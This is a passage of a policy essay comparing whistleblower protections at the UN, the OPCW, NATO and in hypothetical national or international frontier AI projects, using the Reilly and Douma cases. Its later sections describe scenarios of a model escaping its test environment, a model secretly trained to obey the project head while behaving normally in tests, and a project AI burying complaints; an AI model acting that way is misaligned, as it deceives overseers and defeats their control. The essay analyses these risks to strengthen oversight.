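Under the policy, a finding like this should lead to an investigation, but the under-secretary-general for management rejected it in September 2020. She objected that the alternate chair had reopened old complaints, had not asked the administration for comments, which the policy requires, and had proposed permanent remedies before any investigation.

The director of the Ethics Office still wanted an investigation, but recommended that someone other than OIOS carry it out. The director saw an appearance of a conflict of interest, because the media had reported on a recording of a former OIOS investigations chief discussing how to shorten retaliation inquiries. The under-secretary-general sent the case to OIOS anyway. In January 2021 OIOS declined to investigate because it, too, thought the alternate chair had exceeded his powers. A new alternate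 chair then reviewed the case from the beginning and found no prima facie case.

The Dispute Tribunal acknowledged that the policy gave the under-secretary-general no express power to reject the alternate chair's findings, but upheld her decision as a reasonable way to fill a gap in the rules. The UN Appeals Tribunal confirmed the result in June 2025 in *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*. It reasoned that the Secretary-General had delegated the necessary authority to the under-secretary-general, and that the administration in any case had an implied power to disregard a report that went beyond its limits. In a companion judgment the same day, it also dismissed Reilly's challenge to OIOS's refusal and to the fresh review.

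The UN was right that the alternate chair's review was seriously flawed, because he had heard only one side. But he could have corrected that by asking the administration to comment and then reconsidering. The judges' solution weakens the one recommendation in the procedure that is supposed to bind the UN. If an alternate chair orders an investigation, the administration can now decide that the review was invalid, and OIOS can refuse to act on it. Reilly argued that this lets the UN have a case reviewed again whenever it dislikes the result. The judges thought it important that her claims had still been considered.

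### Why the UN could dismiss her

In June 2020 the under-secretary-general told Reilly that she was not authorised to contact governments or the media about her complaints. She continued to do so because she believed the instruction was illegal. Over the following months she posted or shared more than 300 tweets, gave at least ten interviews, and wrote to European Union officials and several governments. The UN dismissed her in November 2021, with pay in place of notice and half the usual termination indemnity.

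The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023) upheld the dismissal, but it also ruled that the policy's exception for outside reports protected her letters to governments. Judge Margaret Tibulya found that the letters met all three conditions:

- Reilly believed, on evidence the UN had not disputed, that the letters were necessary to protect activists and their families.
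- She had reported the practice internally for years, and the UN had never told her in writing what was happening.
- Nobody had paid her.

Tibulya added that the UN's order to stop did not affect whether she was allowed to send them. This helps other staff, because otherwise a manager could cancel the exception by telling someone to keep quiet.

Tibulya described the tweets and interviews, however, as a campaign to "vilify and denigrate the Organization", which the exception does not cover. After this ruling, it would be risky to rely on the policy to protect a report to a newspaper, even though its wording seems broad enough to cover one. A single factual interview might still qualify, because Tibulya was judging hundreds of posts, some of which accused officials of complicity in genocide.

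Reilly also said that Secretary-General António Guterres had told her at Geneva airport in February 2020 that he knew she was a whistleblower. A colleague who was there gave a similar account. Tibulya doubted that he had said so explicitly, and held that it would have made no difference, because the Secretary-General has no power to grant whistleblower status. Staff must satisfy the policy even if he has privately reassured them.

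The disciplinary investigation was flawed. According to an earlier UN appeals body, one member of the panel had abused a disciplinary inquiry to retaliate against a staff member. The panel also interviewed none of Reilly's witnesses. Reilly herself had declined eight invitations to be interviewed. Tibulya decided that the flaws had not affected the outcome, because Tibulya had considered the missing evidence herself. The UN had also counted the letters to governments as misconduct, and the penalty stayed the same even after Tibulya ruled that the letters were protected.

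Reilly's separate complaints of harassment and abuse of authority also failed. She accused the former High Commissioner in March 2017, and the UN closed that complaint without action more than three years later. The UN Appeals Tribunal dismissed her appeal in March 2025.

### Pressure from outside

Campaign groups have repeatedly asked the UN to change its approach. In August 2021 the Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General* accused the UN of using the fresh review to remove Reilly's protection retrospectively, and called for reform of its internal justice system. The UN dismissed Reilly three months later.

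The network has also criticised a 2025 ruling against Francesco Zambon, formerly of the World Health Organization (WHO). Zambon had refused to change a date in a report to make it suggest that Italy had updated its pandemic plan since 2006. The WHO withdrew the report within 24 hours of publishing it, and he later said he had been demoted and isolated. The WHO's own appeal board thought he was probably entitled to whistleblower protection, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *CSOs Release Statement on Dr Zambon Tribunal Result*. But the final decision was made by the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears cases from the WHO and many other international bodies.

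Governments have more leverage than campaigners because they fund the UN. The US Congress used its annual spending laws to withhold 15% of American contributions to an international organisation unless the Secretary of State reported that the organisation had adopted best practices for protecting whistleblowers. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017), which called for wider use of this power, reported that the United States had used it only once by April 2017. The condition lapses if Congress stops renewing it. The threat is also weaker when the United States is already behind on its payments for other reasons, as it often has been.

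UN staff cannot safely campaign for funding cuts themselves. Reilly suggested to a member of the European Parliament that the European Commission might withhold its contribution to the human rights office. Tibulya ruled that Reilly's letters to governments and the EU were protected, but that campaigning publicly for funding cuts was misconduct.

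## What changes when an international body holds secrets?

Emma Reilly's evidence embarrassed the UN, but it contained no technical secrets that a hostile state could use. Most UN work is unclassified, so the Secretariat is a poor comparison for a joint AI project, whose staff might handle the files that make up a powerful model or the plans for preventing its theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are better comparisons. The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the OPCW monitors compliance with the treaty against chemical weapons. NATO is also a useful comparison because its staff work with its members' military secrets.

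### How the weapons inspectorates guard information

Inspectors have to see inside factories and laboratories that governments and companies would rather keep closed. Both agencies gain access by promising to protect what they learn.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is confidential | The secretariat, under a system that the agency's board approves | The state that supplied the information, or the Director-General |
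| What staff promise | Not to disclose confidential information, even after they leave | The same, in an individual secrecy agreement |
| What a breach can cost | Discipline up to dismissal, and prosecution if the Director General waives immunity | The same |
| Where staff can report misconduct | An internal oversight office that answers to the Director General | The same |
| Which tribunal hears staff cases | The International Labour Organization's (ILO) tribunal | The same |

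The OPCW's rules come from its treaty, whose *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the Director-General classify anything whose release could reasonably be expected to damage a state or the working of the treaty. The Director-General also opens investigations into leaks, decides the punishment and can waive a staff member's immunity. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) forbids states to use classification to hide treaty violations. This helps an inspector who suspects a government, but not one who suspects the Director-General's office.

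The annex makes no exception for people who report misconduct. Staff may not tell any government, organisation or person outside the secretariat what they have learned about a state. The UN Secretariat, by contrast, protects some outside reports under narrow conditions. When managers assess an employee's work, they must also pay "specific attention" to how well that person has protected confidential information. A cautious inspector could reasonably conclude that staying silent is better for their career.

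Governments also have power over inspectors, because a state can refuse to admit a particular person. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. No whistleblower policy covers this, because the state is not the inspector's employer.

Both agencies were designed to receive reports of violations by states. An IAEA inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who must pass it to the board, and the board can take it to the Security Council. A joint AI project could copy this route for engineers who discover that a member state is cheating. But the IAEA inspects other people's nuclear programmes and does not build weapons, so its most important secrets are about the conduct of others. An AI project would own the dangerous system itself, and the person receiving the report might be responsible for the danger.

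### What two inspectors alleged about Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but the mission had no mandate to say who had used it.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, was the main author of its first draft report. The draft included the views of German military toxicologists whom the team had consulted in June 2018. The toxicologists thought the victims' rapid foaming at the mouth and sudden collapse did not fit chlorine poisoning. Maté (2026) says in *‘Highly Protected’* that senior officials tried to replace the draft with a version that falsely claimed evidence of chemical weapons use, and that Whelan stopped them with an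 email of protest. Maté is a journalist who has championed the inspectors for years.

The OPCW published a much shorter interim report in July 2018. Its final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. It did not mention the German toxicologists. Whelan also objected that it left out a comparison showing that certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were no more concentrated than in the natural environment.

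The other inspector, Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma. He concluded that they were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would point to the rebels. The final report did not include his assessment. The OPCW told him to send it to a new team investigating who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

### How the documents became public

Whelan complained internally before he went public, though he had already left the OPCW. He wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, in March 2019 and got no answer. When he asked for a meeting, Arias's chief of cabinet told him to write again. Arias replied on 7 June with a reminder of Whelan's secrecy agreement. Whelan (2026) notes that the chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France bombed Syria. He wrote this account himself for The Grayzone, the news site that also publishes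 Maté.

By then Henderson's assessment had leaked. A group of academics who doubted the official account of chemical attacks in Syria had published it on their website in mid-May. In August Whelan asked two former colleagues, who had been with him at the meeting with the toxicologists, to help him reach Arias. They forwarded his email to the chief of cabinet, who answered that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan says the OPCW told him the same day that he was a suspect in the leak. He learned of the chief of cabinet's reply only because the OPCW later submitted it to the ILO tribunal.

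In October 2019 Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks published a first email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). More documents followed. Henderson took his concerns to a meeting at the UN in January 2020. A document circulated by the United Nations (2020) describes him as a member of the team deployed to Douma, but the OPCW denies that he was on the team.

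Whelan's internal complaints went no further than the officials who received them. The law gave Arias primary responsibility for protecting confidential information, so the person best placed to correct the report was also responsible for stopping Whelan from talking about it. A joint AI project could avoid this with an inspector who is cleared to receive any secret and does not answer to the project's director.

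### What the 2020 inquiry found

Arias opened an inquiry in July 2019 and put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge. Two outside investigators assisted her, Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*. They interviewed 29 people. Neither inspector gave evidence, because Henderson declined and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW would not accept.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that both men had committed serious and deliberate breaches. It did not find enough evidence that either had sent Henderson's assessment to the website, the leak that prompted the inquiry.

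The case against Henderson was stronger. The investigators found that he had hired university professors to study the cylinders after the head of the mission told him not to contact outsiders. He had told the professors that the OPCW was officially hiring them and given them a USB drive containing "Highly Protected" files, the most sensitive of the OPCW's three categories. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. If the investigators were right, few whistleblower laws would protect him for giving the professors the files, because he did it to pursue his own study rather than to report misconduct.

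Whelan's breach consisted mostly of talking to people inside the organisation. After he left, he continued to approach OPCW staff about Highly Protected information, which some of them had no need to know. Maté reports that the allegations against Whelan also included his two letters to Arias, the Director-General. A scientist could hardly complain about missing evidence without describing it, and Arias was surely entitled to read it. Under a strict need-to-know rule, even asking a colleague to check whether a concern is justified can be an offence.

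Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that Arias told member states the two inspectors "are not whistleblowers" and had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. But the inquiry covered only breaches of confidentiality. It did not investigate whether officials had distorted the draft, so it could not show that Whelan was wrong about that.

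### The dispute over the science

The OPCW's main reply is that both men judged an unfinished investigation. It did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, after Whelan had left and Henderson had stopped helping the mission. It then examined many more witness interviews and received laboratory results. It also consulted independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. They used computer models to study the cylinders, and Henderson had seen none of their work.

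The OPCW also points out that Whelan agreed to the interim report in writing. That weakens any claim that officials published it against his will, but he could not have agreed to the final report, which came out six months after he left.

In January 2023 the OPCW team that identifies attackers blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter. A toxicologist it did not name had found the victims' symptoms "overall, consistent" with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos of the dead.

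The inspectors' supporters have sometimes claimed more than the documents show. Whelan's draft listed an incident without chemicals as one possible explanation for the deaths, but it did not rule out a chemical attack. Whelan writes that his first letter to Arias was about bias in the investigation, not about whether an attack had necessarily taken place. He could be right that officials improperly left out evidence even if the OPCW is right that a helicopter dropped chlorine on Douma.

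In the tribunal case, the OPCW complained that Whelan's letters contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report". Maté treats this as an admission of a cover-up. The complaint confirms that the OPCW left the information out, but doesn't explain why. The mission may have had good scientific reasons to prefer later evidence. If it did, publishing those reasons would have answered Whelan better than an inquiry into leaks. Al-Bab, which defends the OPCW's findings, accepts that the OPCW's secrecy exposed it to accusations of choosing evidence to suit a conclusion.

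A scientist who tests models for a joint AI project could easily face a similar dispute. Suppose an outside expert warns that a model can deceive its testers, and the final safety report leaves the warning out. The scientist could not tell whether later tests had resolved the concern or a manager had suppressed it. Outsiders could at least study videos and photographs from Douma, and several governments had their own intelligence, but hardly anyone outside a secret AI project could repeat the tests.

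### What the tribunal decided

Whelan challenged his punishment, which included a lifetime ban on working for the OPCW, and won in late 2025, almost six years after Arias imposed it. The ILO tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. He had originally asked for €350,000, and the tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs.

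The judges did not rule on what happened in Douma or on whether Whelan was a whistleblower, so his claim that the case confirmed the inspectors' core allegations goes well beyond the ruling. The ruling was still more than a technicality, because people can't fairly answer charges they don't know. The tribunal also appears to have told the OPCW to withdraw the inquiry's report, which was still on the organisation's website in May 2026.

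The same tribunal had taken a similarly narrow approach to Francesco Zambon, the World Health Organization official, in February 2025. It rejected his retaliation claim but awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs because the organisation should have publicly distanced itself from a senior official's statements about him, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. Staff of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies can therefore take a case to independent judges, but the judges may take years and may never rule on the concern the person raised. Filing a case with the ILO tribunal also does not suspend the decision being challenged, whereas Anders Kompass got a UN judge to suspend his leave in six days.

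In an earlier OPCW case, the member states voted in April 2002 to dismiss the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. He complained to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* that the dismissal was unlawful. It awarded him damages, including pay for the rest of his term, but he did not return to the post. The director of a joint AI project would take the same risk by protecting a whistleblower against the project's most powerful member, which in Forethought's plan is the United States.

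### Staff on loan from a government

International bodies often borrow specialists from governments. These seconded employees work for the organisation for a few years and usually have a job at home to return to. They may formally owe loyalty only to the organisation, but their next promotion may depend on the government that sent them, which can also ask for them back.

Vladimir Yakimetz, whom the Soviet Union had seconded to the UN, resigned from Soviet service in February 1983 and asked for asylum in the United States. The UN barred him from its offices and let his contract expire in December, although his department wanted to keep him. The UN's tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal ground to disturb that judgment. Yakimetz was not a whistleblower. However, an engineer seconded to an international AI project could be in much the same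 position if they angered their own government by reporting misconduct.

Joint AI projects would probably need people with access to secrets, which gives their home governments a second source of leverage over them. The IAEA faced this problem when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2004. Inspectors' nationality still mattered for the most dangerous information, so experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons examined the weapon designs to avoid spreading the knowledge further.

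### NATO and national clearances

NATO routinely relies on national governments for security clearances. Anyone who needs information classified as NATO Confidential or above must hold a clearance from their own government. If Canada withdraws a Canadian employee's clearance, NATO cannot issue a replacement, and the employee can no longer do a job that requires access to secrets.

NATO's civilian staff can challenge their employer before the NATO Administrative Tribunal, which has heard such cases since 2013. If NATO ended an employee's contract because they lost their clearance, the tribunal could examine whether it did so properly. But the tribunal reviews only NATO's decisions, so it could not decide whether a member state such as Canada had withdrawn the clearance as punishment. The employee would have to use whatever remedy their own country offers, and in the US, courts rarely second-guess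 clearance decisions. Military officers on assignment to NATO, and civilians still employed by their governments, generally have to take career disputes to their own governments too.

Employees of an international body can still face prosecution for disclosing its secrets. NATO officials have immunity for their official acts, but the Secretary General can waive it. In 1994, a German court sentenced Rainer Rupp, a West German economist who had spent years passing secrets to East Germany from NATO headquarters, to 12 years in prison. Rupp was a spy, but a home government could also prosecute an employee who gave a newspaper classified evidence of wrongdoing, and under some countries' laws the employee's motive would be no defence.

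A whistleblower could also be constrained by NATO's rule that whoever produces classified information controls it. A British employee who finds evidence of misconduct in an American document cannot lawfully pass it to a British parliamentary committee unless the United States agrees.

National clearances do have one advantage for whistleblowers. If the accused manager is American and the engineer who reports them is Dutch, the US government cannot withdraw the engineer's clearance. It would have to persuade the Dutch government to do so, which might want to hear the complaint first. In a purely national project, the same government would control everyone's clearance.

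A joint AI project would differ from NATO in who produces the secrets. NATO's members create many of them at home and choose what to share, whereas the project would create its most important secrets itself. Its founders would have to decide who controls, for example, a test result that an American contractor produced on a server in Canada with British staff. If they gave control to the contractor's government, the United States could veto the release of most evidence about the project, even to the other governments that own the project.

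## What would an insider in a frontier AI project face under each system?

Private companies build nearly all of today's most capable AI systems, so legislators have written the first AI whistleblower laws for company staff. If a government took over this work, alone or with allies, most of those laws would no longer cover the engineers, who would have to rely on rules like those of the US intelligence agencies or the UN.

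### What protects people who report AI dangers now?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026). The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not mislead the public about those risks. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities is protected from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

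A smaller group, the staff responsible for dealing with serious incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. But the danger has to come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
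- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a human-ordered cyberattack of any size would qualify. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, but the employee can also sue.

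A federal bill would go further. U.S. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with bipartisan co-sponsors. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a supervisor or any member of Congress. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

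No contract could waive these rights. Sayidali and colleagues recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Under the bill, such a promise could not have stopped him from reporting a danger to Congress.

The bill had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but POGO reported on 18 September that the Senate's had failed to reach the floor. If the Senate never debates its version, the amendment's supporters will have to persuade negotiators from the two chambers to add it. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower protections, but it would freeze state laws on AI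 development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze could suspend parts of SB 53, depending on the final wording.

The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, though some member states may be slow to apply this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Insiders can report through an encrypted tool to the European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

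The AI Office can also do more about a report than California's officials can. Since August it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger breaks no law. But the EU has postponed some of the AI Act's other duties, as Reed Smith notes, and companies can't breach those until they apply.

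### Would these laws cover a secret or immune project?

| Law | Classified US project | Joint project with immunity |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Perhaps some employees of contractors in California | Perhaps some employees of contractors in California |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably only people who work for contractors | Probably only people who work for contractors |
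| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost certainly not | Perhaps people who work for contractors in EU countries |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and states generally cannot regulate federal agencies. An engineer at a Californian contractor might still be protected if they reported that the company had lied about its safety plan, but California cannot authorise anyone to give classified evidence to its attorney general.

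The federal bill applies to any "person" engaged in commerce who pays someone for work. US courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so the bill would probably cover a contractor but not an agency. The bill protects only a "lawful act". If a contractor's engineer took a classified test result to a senator without following the security rules, the contractor could argue that the act was unlawful. The engineer would be safer using the existing intelligence procedures.

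In Europe, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Whistleblower Directive does not override national rules on classified information. A joint project might also do civilian work, which the Act could cover, but its founders would probably give it immunity by treaty, as the UN's members did. The companies working for it might have no immunity, in which case their staff could go to an ordinary employment court, unless secrecy rules kept the evidence out.

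A US project could easily end up close to the intelligence agencies. On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

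The task force coordinates policy and does not build AI, so it does not make anyone an intelligence employee. But the DNI also forwards urgent intelligence complaints to Congress. If the task force grew into a national project, one person could be in charge of both running the programme and forwarding complaints about it.

### An engineer finds a hidden test result

Suppose a test shows that a new model can break out of the closed environment where engineers test it. Managers leave the result out of the safety report to the project's overseers, and an engineer finds the original result. Such an escape happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of its test environment through an unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government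 about that risk beforehand.

In the national version of this example, the project is a US intelligence agency overseen by the two congressional intelligence committees. In the joint version, several states run the project under rules copied from the UN. It has its own investigators, ethics office and staff tribunal, and a board of member states oversees it.

**Can the report reach someone independent?** It can in both versions. The US engineer can go to the ICIG, who does not work for the project's managers. The complaint also fits the definition of an urgent concern, because the managers withheld an important fact from Congress. But this route is open only if the project counts as an intelligence activity. An engineer in an Energy Department laboratory might not have the 21-day route to the committees, though the ordinary federal whistleblower law would give them stronger protection against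 retaliation. In the joint project, the engineer would go to investigators, and the project's head cannot dismiss their chief without someone else's agreement.

Either investigator might then struggle to check the claim. An auditor can compare a false invoice with a bank statement, but checking a suspicious test result may mean rerunning the test. That takes access to the model, a lot of computing power and people who can interpret the output. The ICIG already has to request many records through units close to the people under investigation. LawAI raises a similar problem in California, where the offices that receive AI reports will need outside specialists to assess them.

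**Can that person act?** Neither investigator can stop the project from using the model. The ICIG can get the complaint to the committees, which can question the managers under oath and threaten the project's budget. But a committee cannot order an agency to switch off a model. Congress would have to pass a law. A board of member states could give the order because it would be in charge of the project, but it might be slow to agree if major decisions needed large majorities, as in Forethought's plan.

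An insider is more likely to be protected in time under the UN's rules, because the ethics office can step in before anyone retaliates and can recommend interim measures, such as paid leave, during an investigation. The US engineer has to finish the agency's own review before asking for an outside panel.

Both systems protect an engineer's job better than they protect the evidence. Managers who suspect a complaint can cut off the engineer's access to the model on security grounds, and the engineer can then no longer show an investigator where the original result is. Paid leave would not solve this, so investigators would need to copy the files on the day the complaint arrives.

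**Can an outside judge enforce the protection?** The US engineer cannot sue over retaliation. The joint project's engineer can go to the staff tribunal, which might suspend a dismissal within days, as a UN judge did with Anders Kompass's forced leave. An engineer employed by one of the project's contractors could not use that tribunal, and the tribunal could not restore a security clearance that an engineer's own government had withdrawn.

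**Can the engineer lawfully report outside the project?** In the US, the engineer can go to the intelligence committees after giving notice and receiving security directions, but never to a newspaper. The UN's rules normally protect an outside report only after six months without a response. But they drop the waiting period if someone is likely to hide or destroy the evidence, and the managers in this example have already hidden it, so the engineer could argue for a right to go straight to a member government. This is the joint project's biggest advantage in the example, but it depends on the founders copying the UN's rules. The founders of a project with valuable secrets would probably prefer the chemical weapons inspectorate's confidentiality rules, which make no exception for whistleblowers.

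### What if the head of the project is the accused?

Now suppose the engineer finds that the head of the project has had the model trained to obey them personally and to hide this from everyone else. The model behaves normally in routine tests and breaks the project's rules only when the head privately instructs it to. Someone with secret control of the world's most capable AI could use it to spy on colleagues, sabotage rivals or help seize power. Engineers who used the model to train its successors might unknowingly pass on the hidden loyalty.

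SB 53 would fit this case badly even if it applied. It is mostly about models that act without oversight or escape control, but this one would be under human control. The engineer might argue that the model was deceiving its developer, which can count as a serious incident if it also increases catastrophic risk. The federal bill fits better because it covers dangers to national security whatever their cause. If the project was an intelligence activity, the secret training would almost certainly be a "flagrant" abuse under the intelligence rules.

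In a national project, how a complaint is handled depends a lot on how senior the project's head is. If the head reports to the DNI, the ICIG and the DNI can both handle the complaint without a conflict of interest. If the DNI runs the project, the accused is the person who receives the complaint for forwarding, and can also halt the ICIG's investigation on national security grounds. If the president wanted the model for personal use, every official who handles the complaint could lose their job for helping the engineer, and Congress would be the first recipient whom the president could not dismiss.

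If the head of a joint project had the UN Secretary-General's powers, they would appoint the chief of the ethics office and decide whether the engineer gets interim protection, and they could rewrite the whistleblower policy. The engineer would be safest reporting to the chief investigator, whom the head could not remove without the member states' consent. But an investigator with that job security might still give in to pressure from senior officials. The head of the UN's investigations office had it in 2015 and still opened a case against Kompass within hours of a request from the High Commissioner.

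Once the evidence gets out, a government can act with more force than a joint project's board. Federal agents can obtain a warrant, seize the servers and arrest the project's head. A board could dismiss the head but would need a member state's police to seize the servers or make an arrest. Boards can still move quickly when their members want to. In 2002, the member states of the chemical weapons inspectorate voted its head, José Bustani, out of office, though his dismissal was later found unlawful.

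The engineer would be worse off in the national project because the agency head, who is the accused here, makes the final decision on whether to correct a reprisal. A joint project's head could refuse interim protection too, but the engineer could ask the tribunal to overrule a dismissal. They could also argue that fear of retaliation entitled them to go to a member government immediately. In the US, an engineer whose complaint the ICIG doubted would need the DNI's directions before contacting the committees, and the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard shows how long getting them can take when the DNI is the accused.

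Neither system has rules for cases where the project's own AI handles the complaint. Projects are likely to use their AI to screen email, look for leaks and sort incoming reports. If the head secretly controls that AI, it could flag the engineer's message to the head or rank the message as unimportant. The engineer would need to deliver the complaint on paper, or through a system that the project neither runs nor monitors.

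### How long would each system take?

| Procedure | Time allowed or taken | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| US urgent concern, on paper | 21 days | The intelligence committees receive the complaint |
| US complaint about Gabbard, 2025–26 | About nine months | Congressional leaders see a redacted copy |
| US retaliation panel | Up to 360 days after the agency's own review | The agency head accepts or rejects a remedy |
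| UN retaliation case | Up to 180 days, not counting one stage with no deadline | The department head accepts or rejects a remedy |
| UN outside reporting | Six months without a written response | The policy protects a report outside the UN |

The 180 days are the sum of the UN's limits for the first review, the investigation and the department head's reply.

In the table, the 21-day US deadline is for forwarding a complaint and the 180-day UN deadline is for protecting a whistleblower, so the two figures do not show that the US is much faster. The UN is quicker on paper to protect whistleblowers, but the US is quicker to forward complaints because the UN has no deadline for its investigators to pass an allegation of misconduct to the member states. The 21-day limit did not apply to the 2025 complaint, because the ICIG had not found it credible.

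AI companies replace their best models every few months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A complaint that reaches Congress in 21 days could arrive while engineers are still testing the model it describes. After nine months, the project might have replaced that model twice and used it to build its successors. A UN-style wait of six months has the same problem. These delays matter even if the model is never released, because an internal model can still escape or give one person too much power.

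SB 53 sets deadlines that suit the technology better. A developer must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has missed the deadline is protected from retaliation for reporting it. These deadlines bind the company rather than an inspector, and generally apply only after some harm has occurred, so they would not have covered the hidden test result. But they show that a legislature is willing to set an AI deadline in hours.

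### The case for a national project

People who favour a national project can point to Congress, the press and the police. Members of the intelligence committees control the project's money but don't work for it, and those in the opposition party have a strong reason to look for scandals. Politicians do respond to AI insiders. In September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, prompted largely by a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic, according to a Semafor report relayed by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

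But that researcher worked for a private company and could resign publicly without disclosing state secrets. An engineer who left a classified project could not safely explain why. The committees would also depend on the government for evidence, as they did in 2026. Congress is a good check when the parties share power, but a much weaker one when the president's party holds both chambers, because the members most eager to investigate then cannot issue a subpoena.

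A free press can embarrass officials whom a committee has left alone. It could do the same in a joint project, since journalists in several countries would cover it. In both cases, newspapers may be free to publish a classified test result, but the engineer who supplies it risks prison. The press can still help a complaint that is stuck in official channels. In 2026 The Wall Street Journal put pressure on Gabbard's office by revealing that a complaint existed, without needing to print the intelligence behind it.

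Criminal investigators are the national project's clearest advantage. The UN's investigators can interview staff and search the organisation's own systems, but they can't raid a home or arrest anyone. The FBI can do both, so it would be much more useful against a project head who ignores the rules. It would be less useful against a president, who appoints its director and the attorney general. Its agents can also investigate the whistleblowers themselves, as they did in 2007 when they searched the homes of people who had complained about the NSA's Trailblazer system.

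### The case for a joint project

In a joint project, several governments would watch each other. A Dutch or Japanese official who learned that the project's AI secretly obeyed an American would want to know more, and if five governments had received the report, no single one could bury it. The engineer could also choose whom to report to, while a national project can't offer that choice beyond its own legislature.

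Rivalry works less well when one member is much stronger than the rest. In a US-led project like the one Forethought proposes, smaller members might not risk their access to the AI for the sake of one engineer. All the members might also prefer silence if the hidden test result would embarrass them equally. Rivalry can also damage a complaint's credibility. If a Dutch engineer accused an American manager, the manager would probably say that the engineer was acting for the Dutch government. Kompass faced a similar suspicion over France.

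An international organisation also has no Espionage Act, so it can dismiss an engineer for talking to a reporter but can't imprison them. The engineer would still be subject to the secrecy laws of their own country and perhaps of the country where they work. Canada's secrecy law includes a limited public-interest defence, while Britain's highest court ruled in 2002 that the Official Secrets Act gives former intelligence officers no such defence. Two engineers who leaked the same document from the same office could therefore face very different trials. The founders could prevent this by agreeing in the treaty not to prosecute anyone who reports to an approved recipient.

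The staff tribunal is a more solid benefit, though it does little for staff whose short contracts end. Most of Forethought's engineers would work for companies and could not use it unless the founders opened it to them. The founders have no obvious reason to refuse, since a tribunal that hears cases from 500 employees could also hear them from 5,000 contractors if it had enough judges.

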